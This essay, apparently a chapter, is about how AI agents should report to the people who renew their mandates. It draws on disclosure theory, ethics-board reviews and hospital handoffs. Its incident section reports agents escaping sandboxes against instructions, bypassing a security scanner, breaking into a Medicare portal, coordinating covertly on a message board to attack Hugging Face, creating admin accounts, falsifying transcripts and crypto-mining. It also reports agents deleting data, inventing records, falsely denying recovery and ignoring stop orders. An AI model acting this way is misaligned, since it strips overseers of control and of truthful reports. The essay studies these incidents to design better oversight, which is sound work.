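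The unravelling argument has another weakness, which matters especially for renewals because a principal has only a few options. In the apple example, each extra apple raises the price a little. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer whose only options are to buy nothing, a product, or the product bundled with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the bundle if she expects quality of at least 0.75, the product alone if she expects between 0.5 and 0.75, and otherwise nothing.

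If the seller profits only from the bundle, he can do well by revealing only whether quality is above 0.5. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. The seller then sells it half the time, compared with a quarter of the time with full disclosure. A seller with quality of 0.9 gains nothing by being more precise, since the buyer can't buy more than the bundle. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this game, but no longer the only one.

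The buyer's choices resemble those of a principal, who can stop the agent, renew its mandate on tighter terms or renew it unchanged. "The project is on track" could describe a conference in excellent shape or one that needs a smaller budget. The department can reduce this problem by asking for figures, such as rooms booked and money promised, and deciding for itself what counts as on track.

### Readers who trust silence too much

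Readers may be less suspicious of silence than they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in an experiment. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender had provided. The researchers also asked players what they believed, to tell whether receivers misjudged silence or understood it but acted carelessly.

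Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed too little scepticism about what senders had withheld. This excess trust appeared where receivers did not get repeated feedback.

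A head of department is probably in the same position as a receiver without feedback. She may renew a mandate six times and find out about one hidden contract months later, when the hotel sends its bill. She never learns how many of the other times the agent was silent because it had no bad news to report. The experiment can't show how often agents' reports omit bad news, because its senders had something to gain by withholding and an agent may not. But a reader who trusts silence too much will make the same mistake whether the agent concealed the guarantee or forgot it.

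### The case for nil returns

A *nil return* is an explicit statement that there is nothing to report under an entry, such as "Contracts signed this month: none". It is useful because readers who expect nil returns won't assume that a missing line means there was nothing to report.

Suppose the mandate requires a line on contracts every month, and agents that have signed nothing write "none" 95% of the time. Of the agents that have signed a guarantee, half disclose it as before and half leave the line blank. Out of 1,000 reports, 855 say "none", 50 disclose a guarantee, and 95 leave the line blank. Of those 95, 45 come from agents that have signed nothing and 50 from agents that have signed a guarantee, so the chance of a guarantee behind a blank is about 53%. Without the requirement, the chance was about 5% when a report didn't mention a guarantee. The department should now refuse to renew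 the mandate if the line is blank.

The requirement also pays off on average. Without the requirement, the department can expect $16,500 per renewal. If it holds whenever the line is blank, it can expect $17,100. If it sends the report back and gets a true answer at no cost, it can expect $18,000, as much as if every agent had disclosed everything.

A trusting reader could lose this advantage. If the head of department takes a blank to mean "none" and renews, she loses about $6,300 on average each time. Given what Jin and colleagues found, it would be safer to have the software that delivers the report reject any report with a blank line before she sees it than to rely on her suspicion.

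An agent can write "none" when it isn't true, perhaps because it has forgotten the contract. If the 50 agents that left the line blank wrote "none" instead, about 5.5% of the nil returns would be wrong, and the department would be no better off than when it relied on silence. But "none" is a claim that somebody can compare with the action log. If the agent also states where it looked ("none; searched sent mail and the action log for 1–30 June"), a reader can judge whether the search could have found a contract.

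*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) contains a financial version of this. In one of the model's equilibria, managers with nothing to disclose spend money to set themselves apart, and investors assume the worst about any silent manager who spends less. Managers with bad news can then no longer pass as managers with no news, so they stop strategically withholding it. But the spending uses up everything the managers with no news would have gained. A search of the log should use up much less.

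It also helps if the principal can tell independently whether there was anything to report. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a later model by Dye in which firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Software could give a department some of this knowledge by counting the acceptance messages in the log and printing the total beside the agent's entry. Dye's firms disclose more because they care about their price. An agent with no stake in renewal wouldn't respond to that incentive, but the count would still serve as a check on its entry.

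A hundred lines reading "none" would hide the guarantee as effectively as forty trivial entries. The department should require nil returns only where a hidden fact would be likely enough, and harmful enough, to justify the line. It should therefore require one for contracts, which easily meet this test, but not for catering menus.

### When the principal's goal is mistaken

The model's values measure how much each entry helps the department pursue its goal, so they will be wrong if that goal is mistaken.

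Suppose the department wants 400 delegates because last year's conference had 400, but it would really benefit from new research partnerships. Several speakers tell the agent that they would rather attend a workshop for 80 people, where they could talk properly. This news has no value in the model because it changes no decision about how to reach 400 delegates, yet it could be the most useful line in the report for what would benefit the department. Harm to outsiders also doesn't count in the model if the principal doesn't care about it. If the agent's invitations clogged up other universities' inboxes and nobody blamed the department, reporting this would have no value to a department that considered only the consequences for itself.

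The department can correct for part of this if it admits its goal might be wrong. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the target of 400 is a mistake, and that abandoning a mistaken target now would save $40,000. An entry that reliably revealed the mistake would be worth $2,000, two-thirds as much as the entry on the guarantee. That justifies asking the agent every month whether it has come across any reason to doubt the goal itself. A department certain of its goal would value that question at zero and leave it out.

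## Human reports with fixed contents: research ethics reviews and hospital handoffs

Under the decision model, a report with fixed entries and nil returns is the better choice, but only if the reader notices what it contains. Two American practices use such lists, and there is evidence from both of how people fill them in and read them. Ethics boards use a yearly report to decide whether an experiment on people may continue, which is similar to renewing a mandate. Hospital doctors going off shift use a standard list to hand their patients to the next doctor, and researchers have counted medical errors before and after hospitals adopted it.

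### The yearly report to an ethics board

A committee called an institutional review board must approve federally funded research on people before it starts. Under section 46.109 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board must also conduct *continuing review*, which means reviewing the research again "at intervals appropriate to the degree of risk", and at least once a year, apart from some exceptions that date from 2018.

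The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a parallel rule, 21 CFR 56.109, for trials of the products it regulates. FindLaw's *IRB review of research* reproduces a clause on studies of children that were already running on April 30, 2001. Boards had to check those studies against the FDA's rules on children by their next continuing review. Similarly, a department that decides in month two that every contract needs a signature could add that rule when it renews the agent's mandate.

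The federal health department, HHS (2010), recommends that the investigator (the scientist running the study) send the board a progress report with these contents:

- the number of subjects enrolled
- any amendments to the study that the board has approved since its last review
- relevant new information, especially about risks
- unanticipated problems and adverse events, meaning harm to subjects' health during the study, whether or not the study caused it
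- the number of subjects who withdrew, and their reasons if known
- complaints from subjects or anyone else

The investigator also sends the current research plan (the *protocol*), the consent form and any proposed changes. If a separate committee is monitoring the trial's safety, the board should also see that committee's latest report, even if the committee found no problems. For trials at several hospitals, HHS wants the report to state which information the committee reviewed and when. The board can then tell a thorough check from a narrow or outdated one.

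For many studies, HHS accepts an entry on harm that states only that there were no unanticipated problems and that adverse events were as frequent and severe as expected.

The board presumes that the study still deserves approval and looks for new information that would change its mind. It does this largely by comparing figures with the plan. If far fewer people have enrolled than planned, the study may never answer its question. The conference agent's figures need the same comparison, because whether "40 rooms booked" is good news depends on how many the agent expected to have booked by now.

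A board can approve the study, approve it with conditions, defer its decision until the investigator makes changes, or disapprove it. In one of HHS's examples, people already in a study may continue, but nobody new may join until a board member has checked a revised screening procedure. If the investigator seems to have departed from the protocol, the board can renew approval for a month and ask for an explanation. The department could similarly let its agent keep working with the speakers but bar it from signing more contracts until it has accounted for the hotel.

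Boards also see proposed amendments and reports of problems during the year, but HHS doesn't count this as continuing review, which requires someone to reassess the whole project at least once a year. Piecemeal approval has the same weakness as judging the five $4,000 contracts one at a time.

The 2018 exceptions came from a general revision of the rules. The revision aimed to protect subjects better while reducing burden, delay and ambiguity for investigators, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Under the text that Michigan State University reproduces, a board no longer has to repeat its review of studies that qualify for expedited review, a shorter procedure for certain minimal-risk research. The same applies to studies with only data analysis left, or only the collection of follow-up results from patients' ordinary care. A board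 can still insist on a review.

The decision model supports these exemptions because a progress report has little value if serious harm is unlikely, or if the experiment is over and the board has little left to stop. By that reasoning, a department could review an agent less than once a month if it only analyses survey responses. An agent that can sign contracts shouldn't get the same exemption just because its task, organising a conference, sounds harmless.

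### What boards did with the reports

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) describes the yearly reviews as often hurried and superficial. Federal inspectors had spoken to representatives of about 75 boards, sat in on meetings and visited six academic health centres. One board approved several of these reviews in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting. The average agenda at the centres also included 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 adverse-event reports, which left less than two minutes for each item.

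In a companion report, *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), a board member describes checking the yearly summaries for patient deaths during the meeting. If he found none, he generally asked no questions.

Companies sponsoring large trials feared liability for leaving something out, so they sent boards reports of every adverse event. The Supreme Court in *TSC* had feared that managers would do the same with shareholders. One board received about 200 reports a month. The reports seldom gave the number of patients in the trial, so three strokes among 50 patients would have looked the same as three among 5,000. At one centre, the board reviewed 53 reports in two meetings and changed nothing, though some of the reports may have mattered and the members had little means of telling which.

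Investigators also departed from their protocols in ways that boards missed. In an earlier inquiry into medical device trials, the same office had found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites it visited. In one case, researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. In another, a study continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it. Board officials used the term "protocol creep" for smaller departures, in which doses or numbers of subjects drift beyond the approved limits.

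HHS's recommended list includes amendments that the board approved, but not departures that nobody approved. An accurate enrolment figure would reveal the extra implants, but a higher dose might not appear anywhere in the report. Similarly, if the department asked only about "approved changes to the plan", the conference agent's report could omit its postponement of registration.

Boards had the power to inspect research sites but rarely used it, partly because they lacked time and had a tradition of trusting colleagues. One member told the inspectors, "we are not watchdogs". In 1995, federal regulators reminded boards that continuing review must be "substantive and meaningful", and boards responded mainly by following the procedures more closely. A department that orders its staff to "review agent reports carefully" could easily get signatures on time but little actual review.

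These inspectors did not audit individual boards or claim that abuse was widespread. Two professional associations objected that some of the inspectors' wording was alarmist and went further than their methods could support. They have a point, since interviews and site visits can't establish how often a careless review missed something dangerous. But the inspectors watched some of the hurried meetings, which is enough to show that requiring a report and a review doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the report carefully.

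Grob (2000), in *Protecting Human Subjects*, testified to Congress that the health department (HHS) had taken some promising steps, but CancerNetwork reported that few of the inspectors' recommendations for reform were in force after nearly two years. The regulations require boards to decide which studies need checking by someone other than the investigator. HHS suggests choosing some studies at random, along with those that are unusually risky, those run by investigators with a record of violations, and those where a report has raised suspicion. A principal could use similar criteria to choose which of its agent's entries to compare with the action log.

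Later figures on lapsed reviews come from committees that oversee animal research. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, examined about 75 Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities. The share of reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6% in 2011 to 2.7% in 2015. The rate at which investigators kept working during a lapse fell from 47.2% in 2012 to 7.4% in 2015. These figures measure timeliness and compliance, not whether anyone read the reports carefully.

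For a principal, the 47.2% is the most useful of these numbers. People often kept working after their approval had expired, probably because nothing physically stopped them. The department can set its software to withdraw an agent's passwords and payment rights on the renewal date unless somebody has approved another month. The hotel guarantee would still stand, but the agent couldn't sign a catering contract until somebody approved the renewal.

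### A handoff in five parts

A doctor on night duty has more patients than the day staff do, has never met most of them, and works with less supervision, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. She depends on what the departing doctor tells her. An agent's next session is in a similar position when it starts with only the files the last session left.

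I-PASS is a standard order for the handoff, spoken and written, whose name comes from the initials of its parts:

- **Illness severity** is how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary** covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan.
- **Action list** is what the receiving doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans** cover what might go wrong and how to respond.
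- **Synthesis by receiver** is the receiving doctor's restatement of what she has heard, which the departing doctor can correct.

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested I-PASS in the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted medical errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted errors for another six, at the same time of year as the first count. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013. Research nurses looked for possible errors in patients' records, incident reports and staff reports, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

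Across 10,740 admissions, the rate of medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. Including more of the right information barely lengthened the spoken handoff, which went from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

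After training, doctors on busy wards included each item the researchers looked for more often than before. To count as complete, a written handoff needed either a list of tasks or the words "nothing to do", and either a contingency plan or a statement that the doctor expected no trouble. A blank didn't count, which is the same rule as the nil return.

It is less certain how much of the fall in errors was due to the list. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before over the same months, so something else may have improved care. Staggering the hospitals' start dates and comparing the same seasons make that less likely but can't rule it out. The nurses who gathered the incidents knew whether the programme had started, and the doctors who classified the incidents initially agreed only about 70% of the time.

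Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, a change that could be due to chance. Much of the overall reduction came from a single hospital, where the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8. Across the other eight, errors fell by about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not change significantly.

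Besides introducing the five headings, the hospitals trained doctors in a two-hour workshop and role plays, had senior colleagues watch their handoffs and give feedback, and promoted the programme with posters and a logo. The study can't separate the effect of the headings from the effect of these other measures, so nobody knows what a department would achieve by copying only the headings into its agent's mandate.

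Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, followed a similar programme among orthopaedic surgeons. In 705 electronic handoffs, eight of nine items improved and the gains lasted for 18 months, but the rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly. Readmissions and complications have many causes besides a poor handoff, so this doesn't contradict the nine-hospital result, but it does mean that a fuller report is not by itself evidence of better decisions.

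*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites other research that found lasting improvements in a range of settings. But it leaves open whether the programme would last among experienced physicians, because the original study trained junior doctors. Heads of department are usually senior too, and may be just as attached to their own way of reading a report.

### The receiver's restatement

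Members of an ethics board can misunderstand a report and approve it without anyone noticing. A misunderstanding is easier to catch in an I-PASS handoff, because the receiving doctor has to restate the message in her own words while the sender is still there.

The same step could have exposed the omission in the month-two report. Suppose the head of department had to reply with her understanding of the project before renewing the mandate, and wrote, "Delegates have a hotel and we have $102,000 left to spend." The report never gave that figure, but an agent with the contract on file could check it against the department's commitments and reply that $30,000 of the money depends on the rooms selling.

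Having the reader restate the report helps against half-truths because it reveals the false conclusion she drew from true statements. It doesn't help if she writes only "delegates have a hotel", because that repeats the report without showing what she took it to mean. The department would do better to have her state what it owes, what it can still spend and what the agent will do next. She also has to write the answer herself, because a summary from another program wouldn't show what she understood.

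If the agent has forgotten the contract, it can't judge her answer well, so somebody would still have to check her figures against the action log. A departing doctor may also have forgotten something, but the receiving doctor can examine the patient.

Starmer and colleagues counted a restatement as complete if it needed no more than a small correction. Complete restatements became more common after the training, but because all five parts were introduced together, the study can't show how many errors the restatements prevented. Trials of consent forms measure readers' understanding more directly, although those readers don't have to care for patients afterwards.

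### How the lists compare with the six entries

Neither list was designed for an agent, and each reflects what its readers most needed to know.

| Entry in a status report | Progress report to an ethics board | I-PASS handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Resources acquired | No clear place | No clear place |
| Commitments | Only the promises to subjects in the consent form | Partly, as tasks in the action list |
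| Deviations | Approved amendments; enrolment compared with plan | No separate place; may appear in the patient summary |
| Side effects | Adverse events, unanticipated problems, withdrawals, complaints | No separate place; may appear in the patient summary |
| Open risks | New information about risks | Illness severity and contingency plans |
| Intentions | The protocol and proposed changes to it | Action list |

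The lists agree most on what could go wrong and what happens next, which anyone about to let work continue needs to know. Neither list has a clear place for reporting acquired resources. HHS does suggest that boards consider whether an institution still has the staff and money for a study, but this is a check for shortages. The lists probably lack such an entry because a researcher can't easily hire people or open a bank account without the university's other offices noticing. An agent can open a ticketing account in minutes with nobody else involved, so the department needs to add an entry for acquired resources.

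Commitments get little space in either list for a similar reason. A hospital's purchasing office knows what the hospital has agreed to buy, so a doctor going off shift doesn't need to mention it. The consent form records promises to research subjects, but neither list includes the cost of leaving a contract.

The ethics report gives the most space to side effects because the board exists to protect people other than the researchers. Federal rules also bar board members with a conflicting interest from taking part in a review, except to provide information. The head of department, by contrast, wants the conference to go ahead and has less reason to ask about harm to outsiders.

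The evidence about readers applies better to AI agents' reports than the evidence about writers does, because the person who decides on renewal is still human. That person has other work and may have several reports to read, much like a board member at the end of a long meeting. A tired doctor may skip the contingency plan because she wants to go home. An agent may instead leave out the guarantee because it has forgotten the contract or because nobody asked for it, and a fixed list should help with the second problem. None of these studies included AI agents, so they can't show how often an agent would fill in the list accurately.

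Both human lists also rely on professional duties that an agent lacks. An investigator who hides a death can lose the right to run trials, and HHS suggests that boards look for changes in an investigator's medical licence or hospital privileges. HHS also expects the investigator and any monitoring committee, rather than the board, to search the scientific literature for new risks. Since an agent has no licence to lose, the department reviewing its report has to rely more on checking entries against the log.

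The receiving doctor is accountable for the patient once she accepts the handoff, and she has the training to know what to look for and when to act if her colleague writes "watch his breathing overnight". A head of department who has never signed a hotel contract would learn little from "watch the room block", so the agent would have to give her the number of unsold rooms, the amount the department could owe and the last date it can reduce the block.

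## Incident records from deployed agents

Published incidents involving AI agents show what some principals did not know while an agent was working, and what happened next. They also provide a rough test for each entry in a status report, which is whether adding it would have given the principal the missing fact and whether the principal would then have acted differently.

Few of the best-documented cases involve an agent working for a customer. Many come from evaluations, which measure what a model can do, or from training, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and software adjusts it according to the results. Engineers sometimes switch off safeguards for these runs, and often nobody expects a report.

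### Work done against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment, then published the results.

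OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A status report would have needed a line such as "Published the results on GitHub, although you told me to use Slack only". That line could not have made the method secret again, but there is good evidence that it would have affected what OpenAI let the model do next. Incidents like this one led the company to pause internal access to the model, and case records seldom contain such direct evidence that a fact was material.

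The model might not have counted this as a deviation, though, because it had two conflicting sets of instructions and obeyed one of them. If asked whether it had departed from its instructions, it could have answered no with some justification. Asking what it had published, and where, would have made the incident harder to leave out.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. An agent that has forgotten a rule can't report breaking it, so somebody has to check the work against the mandate as the principal wrote it.

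Some deviations change nothing. After building new safeguards, OpenAI tested them by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. An agent that reports only what it changed will omit both attempts. A principal deciding whether to trust it for another month would probably want to know about them, just as the department would want to know if the agent had tried to book a $60,000 dinner and failed because the website crashed.

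### Telling the user in passing

In a different run, OpenAI's model noticed that other systems had solved the same problem and kept their solutions private, and it tried to get those solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner, but it did tell the user in its comments that it was doing so.

The commentary was therefore complete, but the model kept working as it wrote. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the user read the comment in time to object, or at all.

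An agent reports a fact for decision when it tells the person who can act on it, while there is still something to decide, and makes clear what depends on the answer. If it only writes the fact down somewhere the principal could find it, it has merely mentioned it. For example, the conference agent might write "accepting the hotel's standard terms" in a running commentary at two in the morning, between notes about website fonts and parking. The department could find that line later, but this would not mean it had agreed to owe $30,000.

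Under the red-flag rule for ratification, a mention can even leave the principal worse off than silence.

OpenAI's remedy was to add a program that monitors each run from start to finish. If the program finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

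### Deleted records

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a press account of an investor who was building a business application with a coding agent from Replit. He had set limits, with the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 user records. When he asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said it could not.

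The deletion and the false answer affect different decisions. The investor's trust was already fading, so news of the deletion would very likely have led him to stop the agent or remove its access to the database. The false answer is relevant to how he handled the loss, because someone who believes it may spend days rebuilding records that he could simply restore.

The agent needed to report something like "I deleted 1,206 records against your instructions, added 4,000 invented ones, and have not tried to recover the deleted data." The last clause is an assumption, since Huang's account doesn't settle whether the agent tried. An agent that hasn't tried to recover data has no basis for reporting that it can't be recovered. Huang writes that the agent invented the users to cover the damage. A second-hand account can't establish that motive, but the investor needed the same disclosure whatever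 the motive was.

In another of Huang's cases, a researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She messaged it several times from her phone, ordering it to stop, but it kept going until she shut it down by hand.

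If the agent had started by listing the limits it was working under, she might have seen that one was missing. I-PASS has the receiving doctor restate the message for much the same reason, and here the agent would restate its limits. A report at the end of the month would not have helped her, since she was watching the deletions happen.

### The Medicare portal

The best timeline of who knew what comes from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them in chronological order.

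Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty getting the figures, and on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. The portal holds aggregate statistics and no individual patients' records. This happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was involved.

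OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of old runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

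OpenAI and Services Australia both needed to know what OpenAI's model had done. OpenAI was the principal, and it was unaware for eight weeks. Services Australia had no say in whether the model kept running, but it needed to secure its server.

The missing line, under side effects, would have been roughly "I could not find the figure in public sources, so I entered a non-public part of a government server, read internal files and created a test file there". If OpenAI had seen that line in June, it would probably have restricted similar agents sooner, since it did add network restrictions and monitoring later. It could also have warned Services Australia the same week. But no staff could find such a line by reading the reports from billions of runs, so software has to pick out the few that a person should see.

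OpenAI's email shows that companies, too, can mention a fact without presenting it as something that needs a decision. The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had found a way in and read internal files, but it described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public sends tips about security flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and Information Age reports that it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials to hear about it.

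The email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. By 29 September, Anews reports, the company was listing credentials among the things the model had accessed, though it still had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A reader who relied on the email might have left passwords unchanged for more than two weeks.

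That is an argument for stating how far a review has got instead of waiting until it is complete. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The reader has to know that the information is partial. A notice reading "No evidence of access to credentials so far; half the files still to check" would have given the agency a reason to change its passwords anyway.

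### Accounts, keys and a message board

The most elaborate case of acquired resources also comes from OpenAI. In 2026 the company was training and testing agents in environments meant to cut them off from one another and, in many cases, from the internet. In May, during training, some agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared service that supplied their software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. In July, agents in a test of hacking ability set up a new board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on that board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

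These agents first acquired one another's help. By late June, some also had administrator rights over the shared service. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A truthful list of acquired resources would have included those accounts and the help from other agents, though few principals would think to ask about such help.

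Stopping an agent does not revoke the accounts and keys it obtained, just as it does not cancel a hotel guarantee. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this early. OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have.
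- On 27 June, staff answering a security alert traced it to agents that were using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the service crashed under the agents' activity. Investigators then found an unauthorised account and administrator-level access. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it knew about.
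- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The leaders responsible for handling incidents were not aware of the message board or of its significance.
- On 8 July the agents started a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

The decision to resume on 7 July is the closest thing in these records to a renewal. OpenAI let the agents continue after a review, but the people in charge did not know about the board, which some of their colleagues had known about for at least ten days. Someone had noted it while handling an alert, but nobody had raised it with the leaders as a reason to hold off. One Useful Thing, a newsletter on AI, adds that OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service, and that those responsible had not understood how the agents were using it.

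The board was probably material to the leaders' decision, although knowing about it might have led them to tighten the conditions rather than extend the halt. They could have known that agents had taken control of the service, which sounds worse than passing notes, and the evaluations still resumed. But a security hole in a service looks like a repairable fault, whereas agents that pool what they learn are a reason to doubt that the repair will hold and to look for other places where they could meet. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

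An even simpler line, "this task appears to be impossible," might have helped. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given tasks they could not solve, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't allow it. OpenAI observes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit an obstacle. By stopping, they often inadvertently let the user know that the task might be impossible. A more persistent agent keeps going, so its principal no longer gets that information.

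The Hugging Face records also cast doubt on checking the report against the action log, a safeguard that a department would want to rely on. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts. A log is useful as a check only if the agent can't alter it, so the software that keeps it has to run where the agent has no access.

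*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team that trained a model on Alibaba's cloud servers, describes a smaller case. The team first learned of the problem when a firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team matched the times of the alerts to its training records and concluded that the model had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining, although it had not been told to do this in any task. The evidence is the team's own account, which gives no figure for the computing power lost.

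If the account is right, the team would surely have stopped the mining at once, because it raised costs and created legal exposure. Yet an agent could honestly leave the mining out of a list of *new* resources, because the team had already given the model those processors and only their use had changed. To reveal that change, a report would have to compare the computing power consumed with the work it produced, as an ethics board compares a study's enrolment with the plan.

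### Promises to customers

Security software can raise an alarm when an agent scans a network, but nothing similar happens when an agent makes a promise. The first person to mention the promise may be the one who wants it kept.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could book a flight and apply for the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The policy on another page of the same site did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the misleading answer and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent in the full sense.

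A monthly report from the airline's chatbot could have included "Told customers that they can claim the bereavement discount after travel", with the number of customers. No airline would scrap a chatbot over C$650, but it would correct the answer. The number of customers matters because the chatbot may have given many people the same wrong answer, and small promises add up, as the conference agent's five $4,000 contracts did.

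Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, was closer to a mandate that comes up for renewal. The company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office, setting prices and ordering stock. In the first phase, employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free goods, and the shop lost money. Anthropic then in effect renewed the mandate on changed terms, running a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent as manager.

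The discount codes belong under commitments because each one is a promise about a future price. A report on income to date would omit them, since a code doesn't affect the accounts until somebody uses it. In the second phase, the shop's agents planned to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A list of signed contracts would not have included this plan. It belonged under intentions, where a reader who knew the law could have objected in time.

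Anthropic's employees were the shop's customers and colleagues of the people running it, so they saw many of these promises as the agent made them. The conference department doesn't read the agent's correspondence with the hotel, so it can't rely on somebody happening to notice, as Anthropic's office could.

One Useful Thing describes a milder case, in which the newsletter's author asked two agents to help with a task and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He blames himself because he had earlier given it permission to send email. The hotel guarantee arose in much the same way. He wants agents to ask before they spend money or contact outsiders, but a conference agent contacts outsiders all day, so the department would have to apply the rule only to messages that commit it to something.

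### What case records leave out

None of these records shows how often such incidents happen. Companies and reporters write up the cases that did damage or came close, and some of those become public only through leaks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed one incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters published a story about it. The company argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It is still reviewing its tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, so the number of known cases may grow.

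Selection also hides successful disclosures. If the conference agent mentions the guarantee in time and the department reduces its room block, nothing goes wrong and nobody publishes an account. The published cases could therefore look much the same whether agents disclose nearly all material facts or hardly any.

The accounts also seldom include any report the agent made at the end of its run. They show that the principal didn't know something, but not whether the agent left it out or wrote it down where nobody looked. In training, there may have been no report at all. The Replit case is an exception, because the account includes the agent's answer about recovery.

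The settings also don't match the conference very well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the versions its customers use, and OpenAI says these safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A department's agent also wouldn't be trying to pass a hacking test. The Replit agent and the Meta researcher's email agent are better matches because each was working for an ordinary user, but there is less evidence about them.

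Even a well-resourced investigation has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the investigated agents' communication. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

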